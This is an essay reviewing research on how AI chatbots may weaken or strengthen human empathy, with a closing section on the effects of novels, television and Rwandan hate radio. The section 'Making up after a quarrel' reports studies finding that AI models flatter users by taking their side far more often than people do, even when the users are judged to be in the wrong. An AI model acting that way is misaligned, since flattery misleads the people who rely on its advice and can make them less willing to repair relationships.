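Other people get bored, disagree and take offence, so dealing with them takes patience. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, the preface to a new edition of her 2015 book, Turkle argues that people come to understand one another through this friction. A chatbot is easier to talk to because it has no needs and no stake in the conversation, but Turkle warns in *Artificial Intimacy* that it gives no practice in getting along with people. As people's social skills weaken, she writes, "chatbots start to feel like a better option" (quoted in Cole). She also told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people begin to judge human company by what a chatbot can deliver. This last point has some support, since three weeks with a sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with their social lives than three weeks with a neutral one.

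Turkle's case rests partly on her definition of empathy, which includes "committing to stay the course" with someone. A chatbot can't commit to anything, so by that definition it can only perform empathy. That may be right, but it doesn't establish whether talking to a chatbot makes the user less empathetic. Medical students practise breaking bad news to actors, and this can be useful if the actor responds as a patient might, even though the actor hasn't lost anyone. On that view, most chatbots are poor practice because they are too easy to talk to, which their makers could change.

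In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued more generally that newer technologies might cause "moral deskilling". People acquire moral skills through practice, and she thought technology might take that practice away, as factory machines had taken over the tasks that kept craftsmen skilled. For example, people learn by trial and error when a grieving friend wants to talk and when he wants to be left alone. Someone who never learns this may mean well and still do harm. Vallor's idea applies to people who no longer have to give comfort as well as those who get it from a machine. She also thought technology could strengthen moral skills, but doubted that the market encouraged this.

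To show deskilling, researchers would need to test how well people empathise without AI's help, before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who had not used it. The test would have to measure performance, such as how accurately people guess what someone else is thinking. It should also pay people for good answers, because if heavy users caught up with everyone else when paid, they would have lost interest rather than ability. Vallor's version needs a more practical test, such as whether an upset friend feels better after talking to the person being tested. In either case, the loss would have to persist after people stopped using AI.

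There is a partial precedent in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop, but it makes it more believable that using AI can weaken a skill.

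The doctors had been using AI for the same task the researchers judged them on, whereas most chatbot users still deal with people every day. Americans spend about seven waking hours a day with others, so replacing half an hour of that with a chatbot would still leave them plenty of practice. Turkle's argument is stronger if chatbots replace difficult conversations, such as the one after a row, because chatting with colleagues may give people no practice at apologising.

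### Making up after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often AI takes the user's side. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. The models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In a set of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

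These rates exclude replies that took no clear position. On general advice questions, the typical model's rate is based on about 885 of the 3,027 questions. Companies have since released newer models, which may be more or less sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds.

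| Experiment | People | Felt more in the right | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare people who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones. Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were about the same size whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether people thought a human or an AI had written it, although they trusted a "human" adviser more.

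Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Three-quarters of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received sycophantic ones. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though apologising is easy in an experiment. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

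It is hard to say how much of this is due to flattery, because the other chatbot criticised what the user had done. In the live chat, willingness to make amends averaged about 4.9 out of 7 after criticism and 4.4 after flattery. Without scores from people who had talked to nobody, we can't tell whether flattery lowered willingness, criticism raised it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and report that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

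In ordinary life, the effect of a sycophantic chatbot depends on whom people would otherwise have asked. A man who asks a chatbot instead of his blunt sister misses her advice to apologise. If he would otherwise have asked a friend who always takes his side, using the chatbot may make no difference.

The researchers asked about intentions immediately after the reply or chat, so the experiments can't show whether anyone went on to apologise. Someone still annoyed at the end of the survey might have apologised a few days later. In the live chat, some participants may have been right to think that the other person owed them an apology.

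Press coverage has overstated the evidence. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026) summarises the research by saying that sycophancy "erodes empathy and accountability". Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to take responsibility, but they did not measure empathy.

### A neutral comparison and no effect

Ibrahim and colleagues measured perspective taking, which is a part of empathy, and found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not reduce it. Cheng and Lee also worked on this research, so the difference in results doesn't come from rival groups of researchers.

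The most obvious explanation is that Ibrahim's team compared the sycophantic AI with a neutral one rather than a critical one. If much of the effect in Cheng's experiments came from criticism making people more conciliatory, it would shrink or disappear with a neutral chatbot as the comparison.

The two teams also measured different things. A woman may understand why her flatmate is furious about the washing-up and still think she owes no apology. A chatbot that takes her side could make her more certain that she owes none without making her worse at understanding her flatmate's view.

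Chance is a less likely explanation. An experiment with 1,099 people in two equal groups would usually detect a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. In Cheng's live chat, willingness to make amends dropped by roughly 0.26 standard deviations, an estimate based on the margin of error. If sycophancy had reduced perspective taking by that much, Ibrahim's team would probably have seen it, though they could have missed a smaller effect.

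Their three-week trial is also mildly reassuring. Compared with the neutral AI, twelve sessions with the sycophantic one had no measurable effect on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong (*d* = 0.01). People also did not rate themselves more highly against the average person. They rated themselves slightly more highly against the people in their own lives (*d* = 0.11), but the difference was not statistically significant. So the certainty that Cheng and colleagues found after one exchange may not grow into a general belief that one is always right. However, neither humility nor self-rating is a measure of empathy, and the sycophantic AI's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other AIs' advice.

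### Leaving the comforting to AI

A chatbot might also affect people who never use it for support. If a man knows that his flatmate tells ChatGPT about her panic attacks, he may feel less need to ask how she is. Madhulika Shastry and Kurt Gray, psychologists at Ohio State University, call this empathy offloading, which means leaving an AI to comfort someone.

The preprint *Go Cry to GPT* (Shastry and Gray, 2026) reports four preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers set out their plans before collecting data. In the first, which was correlational, people who thought AI was more capable of empathy were more willing to leave empathising to it. In the second, the researchers changed how capable AI seemed, and people who saw it as more capable left more of the empathising to it. In the third and fourth, participants who learned that someone had received emotional support from a language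 model became less willing to empathise with that person, took their perspective less and offered fewer empathic responses. Across the studies, people also asked fewer empathic questions, were less inclined to help and spent less time comforting others.

Time spent and responses offered are better evidence than ratings because they measure what people did. But the summaries of this work give only the direction of the effects, not their size, so it is hard to judge how much they would matter between friends.

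People in the last two studies may also have held back simply because someone who has already had support needs less of it. They might have held back just as much if a human had done the comforting. To test whether AI has a distinct effect, researchers would need to compare how people respond to someone comforted by AI, by a human, or by nobody. Even if people held back equally in the first two cases, AI would still change a great deal in practice, because it is available to everyone at any hour and human support is not.

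Offloading empathy to AI fits what psychologists already know about effort. In 2019, Daryl Cameron and colleagues repeatedly let people choose between feeling what a person in a photograph felt and describing the person. Participants chose empathy only about a third of the time, mostly because it seemed harder. People were therefore avoiding empathy before they could hand it to a chatbot, and AI may make avoiding it easier to justify.

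Shastry says the likely result is that people who want empathy will take their troubles to AI, and those who might have given it will stop offering. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, a chapter by Shastry, Gray and a colleague, predicts that this will weaken kindness in relationships. The prediction is theoretical, and the four studies support only the part about giving empathy.

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, is more hopeful, arguing that AI can express empathy without some human biases and that this could improve people's welfare. Someone whose illness bores or frightens their friends, for example, loses little if a chatbot comforts them instead, because those friends were never going to. The two arguments are compatible, since lonely people could benefit from the same chatbots that give everyone else a reason not to ask how they are.

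Offloading is a loss of willingness, and it depends on what people believe about the situation. If the flatmate said that ChatGPT was no help, the man might listen as well as he ever had. He would have to leave the listening to AI for years before he lost practice in the way that worries Turkle and Vallor.

### Seeing people as more like machines

Socially skilled machines may also change how people see one another. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, suggest that people see a machine as more human when it seems to have feelings. People still think the machine has less of a mind than a human, so grouping the two together leads them to see humans as more like machines. Kim and McGill call this assimilation, and they predicted that it would make people more tolerant of harsh treatment.

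In the five main experiments, participants watched a short video or read a description, then answered questions about people or made a small choice. None of the experiments involved a conversation with AI.

| What participants saw | People | Outcome | Socially skilled machine | Comparison machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a robot dancing, or doing parkour | 195 | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
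| Same videos, robot with ordinary abilities | 451, with the row below | Seeing people as less human (1–7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Same videos, robot with X-ray and infrared vision | | Seeing people as less human (1–7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Description of an AI therapist, or a survey tool | 651, including a third group | Seeing people as less human (1–7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| Article on AI with, or without, emotional skill | 280 | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
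| Description of a customer service assistant | 331 | Gave a 25-cent bonus to a fund for staff | 37% | 50% |

The harsh treatment in the first experiment included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Both groups mostly opposed these ideas, but those who had watched the robot dance opposed them a little less.

The robot with X-ray vision reversed the effect. Kim and McGill had predicted this, because a machine with such inhuman abilities is hard to group with people and may make them seem more human by contrast. In the therapist experiment, the third group read about an AI that excelled at medical diagnosis but had no social skill. They did not see people as less human than the group that read about the survey tool did, so an AI's intelligence alone doesn't seem to lead readers to see people as less human.

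The last two experiments are the most striking because people gave up something real, but both results have other possible explanations. An enthusiastic article about AI might make a technology company such as Amazon more appealing than Costco. In the donation experiment, the comparison description mentioned that customers might go on to speak to a human operator, which could have reminded readers of the staff they were about to help. Kim and McGill also tested whether their proposed chain of thought explained people's choices. Its contribution was statistically significant, but in the gift card experiment it accounted for less than a tenth of the effect (0.04 out of 0.51 in their model's units).

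Seeing less humanity in other people gives a person less reason to empathise with them, but it is not the same as empathising less. The changes may also be brief, and a slightly lower view of humanity after watching a dancing robot could easily fade within hours. People who talk to a warm chatbot every day might have that lower view more often, or they might learn how unlike a person the chatbot is, which by Kim and McGill's reasoning could reverse the effect.

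### Does rudeness to machines carry over?

Immanuel Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people too. Some writers now say the same about machines. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, who ran the Replika trial, argued in 2024 that the way people treat an AI is more likely to affect how they treat others if the AI seems conscious to them. Shouting at a companion chatbot might then be practice for shouting at a partner. It might also release the person's anger, although research on aggression gives little support to the idea that venting helps.

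The few direct tests concern voice assistants and simple characters. Nathan Burton and James Gaskin (2019) surveyed 274 students and found no significant link between how politely they treated digital assistants and how they treated people. The students reported their own behaviour, and rude people may not notice that they are rude.

Alexis Hiniker and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in which an animated character taught 22 children aged 5 to 10 to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. Most of the children later tried the word on a parent who was talking slowly, often as a joke, but few tried it on a researcher they hardly knew. A habit learned from a machine can spread to people, but even young children seem to choose where to use it. "Bungo" was also harmless, so a child might be more careful with an insult.

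The two-month trial of *Grand Theft Auto V* tested something similar for longer and found no meaningful change in players' empathy. But a companion chatbot can remember a user's name and ask why he is angry, which a pedestrian in the game can't do, so cruelty to a chatbot may be better practice for cruelty to a person.

Milder habits might carry over too. *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a theory that people who use customer service chatbots gradually adopt the machines' pace and logic. Despite the headline, the researchers have not yet tested the theory on anyone.

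### Has anyone lost the ability to empathise?

No study appears to have shown that using AI causes a lasting loss of the ability to empathise. Ibrahim's team came closest to testing this ability by measuring perspective-taking, but they did so after a single conversation. The longer chatbot trials measured loneliness, attachment or satisfaction. Perry and Cameron's academic book *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the risk that empathy will atrophy as a question to explore.

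Shastry is now running a three-week diary study of couples in which one or both partners talk to ChatGPT about their problems. It should show more about how partners support each other than any experiment with strangers can. But three weeks may be too short to detect the loss of a skill that adults have practised for decades.

Children are a harder case because they are still learning to empathise. A 40-year-old who confides in a chatbot already knows how to apologise and may need only a reason to do it, but a ten-year-old who takes every falling-out to a chatbot might not learn how. To find out, researchers would have to follow children for years and watch how they handle real quarrels, because the experiments on adults can't show how children develop.

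## Can AI make people better at empathy?

An AI coach can quickly improve the messages people write to someone in distress. The best evidence comes from a 20-minute experiment in which an AI also played the person in distress, so it shows how people express empathy but is weak evidence of how much they feel. Readers often rate comforting messages written by AI above those written by people, but tend to value them less once they know an AI wrote them.

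### Coaching between conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI playing a person in trouble, such as someone who had just lost a job or was grieving for a parent. Each participant had three text conversations of about four minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Between conversations, one group got no help, one watched two videos of under a minute each by a communication expert, one got written feedback from an AI coach that had read their conversation, and one got both the videos and the feedback.

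GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the characters, did the coaching and scored the results. It rated six habits on five-point scales, giving a total between −12 and 12. Inviting the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing that one has understood raise the score. Giving unrequested advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings lower it. If someone shared news of a redundancy, the reply "I found something better, and so will you" would score badly, and "That sounds awful, what happened?" would score much better.

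| Help between conversations | Average gain (standard deviations) | People who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

"Reliably" means by more than the ordinary variation between conversations. So the coach raised the average a good deal, but most individuals changed too little for anyone to be sure they had improved.

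The headline gain of 0.98 standard deviations is a little high. Kumar and colleagues treat the gain of about 2.9 points as one standard deviation, but scores before any coaching had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. By that measure, the gain is closer to 0.7, which is still large for such brief training.

The coach taught the same six habits that the scorer looked for, so people could raise their scores just by following instructions. To check the scores, the researchers asked 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations and pick the one that would make someone feel more heard. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.75). Kumar and colleagues estimate that an onlooker would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to these choices gives only about 58 percent for a 2.9-point gap in scores.

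The study tested participants only once, minutes after the coaching and with another AI character, so it can't show whether they comforted a friend any better the following week. Kumar and colleagues also limit their claims to strangers, acquaintances and coworkers, because comfort between spouses or old friends draws on a shared history that these conversations lacked.

After their conversations, 87 percent of participants said they had shown quite a bit or very much understanding, but GPT-4o rated only 9 percent that highly. Participants' scores on two empathy questionnaires explained less than half a percent of the variation in how well they comforted the character. Kumar and colleagues conclude that people feel empathy without knowing how to express it. Some participants may instead have claimed more feeling than they had, especially for a fictional character. The quick improvement fits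 the first explanation better, because a few tips would not do much for someone who didn't care. Either way, self-rated empathy, which is a poor guide to scores on performance tests, may also be a poor guide to how well people comfort one another.

If everyone learned empathy from the same AI coach, they might all start to sound like it. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found that one sequence of moves, such as validating a feeling and then paraphrasing it, fitted 83 to 90 percent of AI replies, while human replies varied more. Coached participants mostly kept their own wording. They copied one of the coach's suggested phrases in full in about 1 percent of later conversations, though they reused a fragment such as "it sounds like" in around a quarter.

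Feedback seems to matter more than practice. Kumar's comparison group had just as many conversations and hardly changed. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise on an AI patient with or without feedback. Those without feedback became less empathic (*d* = −0.52), while those with feedback did not, and the difference between the groups was *d* = 0.72. This gives some support to Turkle's doubts about chatbots as practice, since an ordinary chatbot rarely tells users when they have turned the conversation to themselves.

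### When AI supplies the words

In *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested a different kind of help, an AI tool named HAILEY that suggests changes to a reply as someone writes it. Before ChatGPT came out, they recruited 300 people from TalkLife, a website where users support one another through mental health problems. Everyone had a short lesson in empathy and then answered ten existing posts. A randomly chosen 139 could also use HAILEY, which offered sentences to insert or swap in. For example, it might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

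Replies scored automatically from 0 to 6 averaged 1.77 with the tool and 1.48 without it (*d* = 0.24). The gain was larger among people who found the task hard (0.43). Other TalkLife users preferred the assisted replies 47 percent of the time and the unassisted ones 37 percent, with the rest tied. The researchers did not ask the people who wrote the posts what they thought of the replies.

Most people who consulted HAILEY clicked to insert its suggestions into their replies, so the higher score partly reflects the tool's writing. Kumar's participants had to find their own words in the next conversation, which makes their gain better evidence of learning. Someone who relies on suggested sentences for a year could improve by seeing good examples, or could become worse at writing without them, as the Polish doctors seem to have become worse at spotting growths without AI. To find out, researchers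 would have to test people again without the tool.

Live suggestions can also disrupt a conversation. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), peer supporters said that prompts from a language model gave them confidence when they were unsure what to say. But they had to read, judge and adapt each prompt while keeping up with a distressed person, and late or unsuitable prompts interrupted the exchange. A listener who keeps checking suggestions pays less attention to the speaker, which is much the same as Turkle's complaint about phones at dinner.

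Using AI may also make the writer seem less caring. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a consistent finding that people who send thanks, apologies or condolences seem less warm if readers know that AI helped. The proposed reason is that an assisted message is weaker evidence of what the sender is like. If so, disclosing AI help should not make the sender of a boast or an accusation seem any colder, because it also weakens evidence of bad character. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) tested 261 readers and found that disclosure made writers seem less caring and trustworthy, particularly in social and emotional writing. The size of the effect depended partly on how much of the writer's own effort readers could still see.

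### Why people like AI comfort, and like it less with a label

In *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), Desmond Ong, Amit Goldenberg, Michael Inzlicht and Anat Perry reviewed the research on comforting messages written by AI. They report that people rate these messages as more empathic than ones written by humans, but rate a message as less empathic if they believe an AI wrote it.

Researchers can separate the effect of a reply's content from the effect of who people think wrote it by sometimes mislabeling the author. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) had people describe a difficult situation of their own, then gave them a reply written by a human or an AI and labeled as either. People felt more heard when the reply came from an AI, and also when it was labeled as human.

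Labelling advice as AI-written can lower its ratings, but in one study it still rated higher than human advice. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate relationship advice out of 5. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 for quality when labelled human and 3.91 when labelled AI, while human advice labelled as human averaged 3.64. The effect of the label was not statistically significant, but the researchers had excluded nearly a third of the original participants for failing a check on whether they remembered their instructions. In a second experiment with 500 people, the label appeared on every page. The AI label lowered ratings of quality and of how far the author seemed to share the reader's feelings, but did not significantly lower ratings of understanding or caring.

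In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues found a clearer drop in how much people valued replies they thought AI had written. The drop, found across nine studies with 6,282 people, was mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. That makes sense if readers think a machine can work out what is wrong but can't feel sympathy.

How much higher people rate AI empathy than human empathy depends a lot on who writes the human replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined painful events and chose whether to receive a reply from a person or an AI, always knowing which was which. The AI's replies were rated more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. The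 gap shrank to about 0.2 points when the human replies came from trained crisis responders or were ones that earlier raters had judged highly empathic. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also found an AI lead over crisis responders, but its 556 raters were judging replies meant for someone else.

The human writers in these experiments were strangers, so even if AI is better than a stranger at comforting someone, it may still be worse than a sister who remembers the last time this happened. Mark Thornton, a psychologist quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, says AI gets high ratings because a language model combines the ways that huge numbers of people have comforted one another, which smooths out any one person's clumsiness.

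Even so, people usually chose the human. In the first three of Wenger's studies, they did so 57 to 62 percent of the time, but then rated the AI's replies higher.

### Would AI comfort add to human kindness or replace it?

Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom begin their case for empathic AI by asking whether people feel heard, leaving aside whether a machine can really empathise. Humans limit their empathy because they tire of giving it and prefer to give it to their own group. A machine that doesn't tire or take sides could reach people who now get very little empathy.

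Much of this can be tested. Inzlicht and colleagues based their claims about ChatGPT's stamina and impartiality on their own trials, which other researchers could repeat on a much larger scale. It is harder to settle whether recipients benefit. AI can relieve loneliness for an hour or a week, but two weeks of texting a supportive chatbot worked no better than keeping a journal. Inzlicht and colleagues also share two of Turkle's worries, that people used to tireless sympathy might judge their friends more harshly and might get worse at giving sympathy themselves.

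Madhulika Shastry, Sharlene Fernandes and Kurt Gray expect the losses to outweigh the gains. In *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, they point out that asking for comfort is an imposition, and that friends often respond with unwanted advice. They argue that an AI that is always available and sympathetic removes the reason to ask friends, who will be glad to escape a tiring duty.

The prediction about giving comfort has some experimental support, since people offered less of it to someone who had already been comforted by an AI. The evidence on seeking comfort is mixed. Wenger's participants mostly chose humans, but they picked AI about four times in ten even when a human reply was just as quick and burdened no one. Asking a friend takes more courage than asking an unknown undergraduate, which should push people towards AI, but a friend is also more appealing. In the month-long ChatGPT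 trial, daily personal conversations made people more inclined to take their next problem to an AI. A proper test would record, over a year or more, how often people confide in one another and how often they get comfort when they do.

Kumar's results suggest one way to make the prediction less likely to come true. About 22 percent of participants' messages contained something that discourages people from confiding, such as unwanted advice, and coaching made this less common. Shastry and colleagues make an exception for AI that only reinforces human empathy, and Inzlicht and colleagues also suggest using AI to improve it. The two camps therefore disagree much more about chatbots that comfort people than about those that teach people to comfort others.

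Perry's objection in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) is that human empathy leads us to expect closeness and commitment later, and that this expectation is less reliable when empathy takes little effort or is automated. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a new friend would stand by you in a crisis. Friends who would stand by you send a thoughtful letter after a bereavement 80 percent of the time, and the others do so 20 percent of the time. If a letter comes, the chance rises to 80 percent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2)). But if AI makes such letters so easy to write that 70 percent of the others send one too, a letter raises the chance only to 53 percent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7)), even if your friend wrote every word.

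Perry's theory predicts both the penalty for an AI label and Rubin's finding that people valued supposedly human replies less if they suspected AI help. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments in which the effort people thought a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they perceived.

Wenger's results complicate this, because participants in the first two studies thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Perhaps they judged effort by how full and careful a reply looked. But perceived effort was more strongly linked to feeling heard when the reply came from a person. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort (out of 5) went with feeling 1.09 points more heard for human replies and 0.72 points more heard for AI replies.

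These experiments measure reactions to single messages, mostly from strangers, but Perry's main claim is about what happens between people afterwards. To test it, researchers would have to follow real friends and see whether those who write comforting messages are more likely to help later, and whether that link weakens as more of them use AI to write. If it does, people may rely more on signs of commitment that are harder to automate, such as hospital visits.

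## What did earlier media do to whole societies?

Trials of apps and chatbots last weeks or months, and most change the habits of scattered individuals. Older media offer a longer record, including towns and villages where nearly everyone got a new medium at about the same time. Television reduced group life in the places where researchers could best isolate its effect, and hate radio in Rwanda probably made killing start sooner in some areas. Hardly any of this research measured empathy, but one field trial of a Rwandan radio drama did and found a slight increase.

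### Novels and sympathy

In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt argued that novels widened sympathy in 18th-century Europe. She focused on novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie*, in which readers seem to overhear the characters' thoughts. Pamela is a maid resisting her employer's advances, and a nobleman who wept over her had to imagine that a servant's inner life was much like his own. Hunt thinks imagining this made it easier to believe that all people have equal rights, which the American and French declarations proclaimed within thirty years of *Julie*.

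*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes widespread 18th-century fears that reading novels was addictive and led to reckless and immoral behaviour.

Hunt's evidence is mostly timing and what readers wrote about their feelings, and other things could explain the same change, including religious dissent, philosophy and political pamphlets. The people who drafted declarations of rights were among the readers, so these books could have influenced the declarations even though few people can have read them. Just before the Revolution, only about half of French men and a quarter of French women could sign their names. A stronger objection is that readers who sympathized with fictional characters often didn't extend that sympathy to real people. Thomas Jefferson, for example, recommended fiction as moral training and enslaved hundreds of people. The historian Samuel Moyn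 also objects that the rights declared in 1789 belonged to citizens of a nation, so they were not yet human rights in the modern sense.

David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano (2013) tested a more modest idea, that reading a few pages of literary fiction makes people better at recognizing what others think and feel. In five experiments, people who read literary fiction did better on tests such as Reading the Mind in the Eyes than people who read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. Maria Panero and colleagues (2016) combined three research groups' attempts to repeat the result, with 792 participants, and found no advantage for literary fiction. Kidd and Castano replied that those groups had included people who probably hadn't read the passages. But a separate project that repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* also failed to reproduce the finding.

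David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) pooled 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved people's understanding of others by a small amount, about 0.15 standard deviations on average. These experiments are weak evidence for or against Hunt's thesis. They mostly tested people minutes after they read a short passage, whereas Richardson's *Clarissa* runs to almost a million words. Understanding a character is also different from deciding that one's servant has rights.

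### Television and the village savings club

The political scientist Robert Putnam made the best-known case against television in *Bowling Alone* (2000). Americans had been joining fewer clubs, attending fewer meetings and inviting friends home less often since the 1960s, and Putnam guessed that television and other electronic entertainment accounted for perhaps a quarter of the decline. Each extra hour of daily viewing was associated with about 10 percent less civic activity. But people who don't go to clubs or meetings have more time to watch television, so the causation could run the other way.

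Putnam relied on a single study for evidence of cause. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues studied a Canadian town, which they called Notel, in a valley that blocked television signals until 1973. They collected data shortly before television arrived and again two years later, both there and in two similar towns, one that already had one channel and another that had several. After television came, people in Notel took part in fewer community activities, and children became more aggressive in the playground. Aggression hardly changed in the other two towns, so a national trend probably doesn't explain the increase in Notel. But something else that happened in Notel during those two years could have caused the changes.

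For *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) surveyed more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, Indonesia, where mountains block signals to some villages but not to others nearby. Olken compared villages in the same district, where the number of channels a village could receive had little to do with its other characteristics. So if villages with better reception had less social life, television and radio were probably the cause.

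Each extra channel was associated with about seven more minutes of television a day and seven more of radio, since villages that receive one signal well tend to receive the other well too. It was also associated with about 7 percent fewer social groups, or about a dozen fewer in the average village, which had 179 groups, one for every 15 adults. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and informal savings clubs were among the most affected. People did not make up for this by meeting informally, and they also reported trusting others less.

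A second comparison had a similar result. Most of Indonesia had only one television station, run by the state, until private stations began to spread in 1993. Between 1990–91 and 2003, each new channel that reached an area lowered a resident's chance of taking part in any social group in a three-month period by 2.4 percentage points.

This is stronger evidence of displacement than any trend in time use. But fourteen minutes a day doesn't obviously make people less trusting, so Olken suspects that television and radio did more than use up time. The study cannot separate the effects of the two media, or the effect of the hours people spent on them from the effect of what they saw and heard.

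Less social life did not lead to worse government either, at least in the one project Olken examined. All the villages were building roads with public money and holding open meetings to supervise the work. Fewer people came to the meetings where reception was better, but just as many spoke, and officials did not steal more. Olken measured theft by having engineers estimate what each road had actually cost. A society can evidently lose a fair amount of group activity without harming every institution that depends on it. The study did not measure empathy, and villagers who joined fewer savings clubs may have cared about their neighbours as much as before.

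### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government led a genocide against the Tutsi minority that killed at least 500,000 people in about three months. A popular radio station with close ties to the extremists, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Its broadcasts also made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

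Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used hills as Olken had used mountains. From the positions of the transmitters and the shape of the land, the economist calculated how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM, then counted the people whom courts later prosecuted for violence there. In simplified form, the equation was:

log(prosecutions) = *b* × (share of village with reception) + village characteristics + commune + error

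The "commune" term makes the calculation compare villages in the same small area. The estimate of *b* was about 0.5, so a village with full reception would have about 65 percent more people prosecuted than one with none (*e*^0.5 ≈ 1.65). The effect on the whole country was much smaller because most villages had poor reception. By this estimate, RTLM led about 51,000 people to participate, or 10 percent of all participants.

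RTLM's broadcasts accounted for a larger share of militia violence, 29 percent, and most of that occurred in villages near those with good reception. Militia members who heard the broadcasts seem to have recruited men from the next village. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no significant effect. That suggests the effect came from what RTLM broadcast and not from radio itself.

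Scott Straus, a political scientist, doubts that radio was as important in the Rwandan genocide as is often claimed. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* draws on a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators. Of the 176 who answered the question, 85 percent said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. The most inflammatory broadcasts in the surviving transcripts also date mainly from mid-May onwards, when most of the killing was over. Straus concludes that the radio station RTLM had a real but marginal effect, by emboldening hardliners and helping them coordinate. He repeated that view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

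Perpetrators may lie, but the radio would have been a convenient excuse, and the fact that most did not blame it makes their answers a little more believable. Those answers are also easier to reconcile with the 10 percent estimate than they first appear. A man whose neighbour came to the door with a machete and told him to join in would say that the neighbour recruited him, even if the neighbour had been listening to RTLM. And 15 percent of those who answered said that radio had led them to take part.

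Other critics question the data. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that good reception does not show who listened. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, at markets and at friends' houses, and one militia member sat on the roof of his shop to catch RTLM, then told people what he had heard. Danning, who works for a free-speech organisation, also found that adding reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions of how many people took part. Neither point is decisive, because random errors in measuring who listened would usually make an effect look smaller than it was, and a real but modest influence may add little to a prediction.

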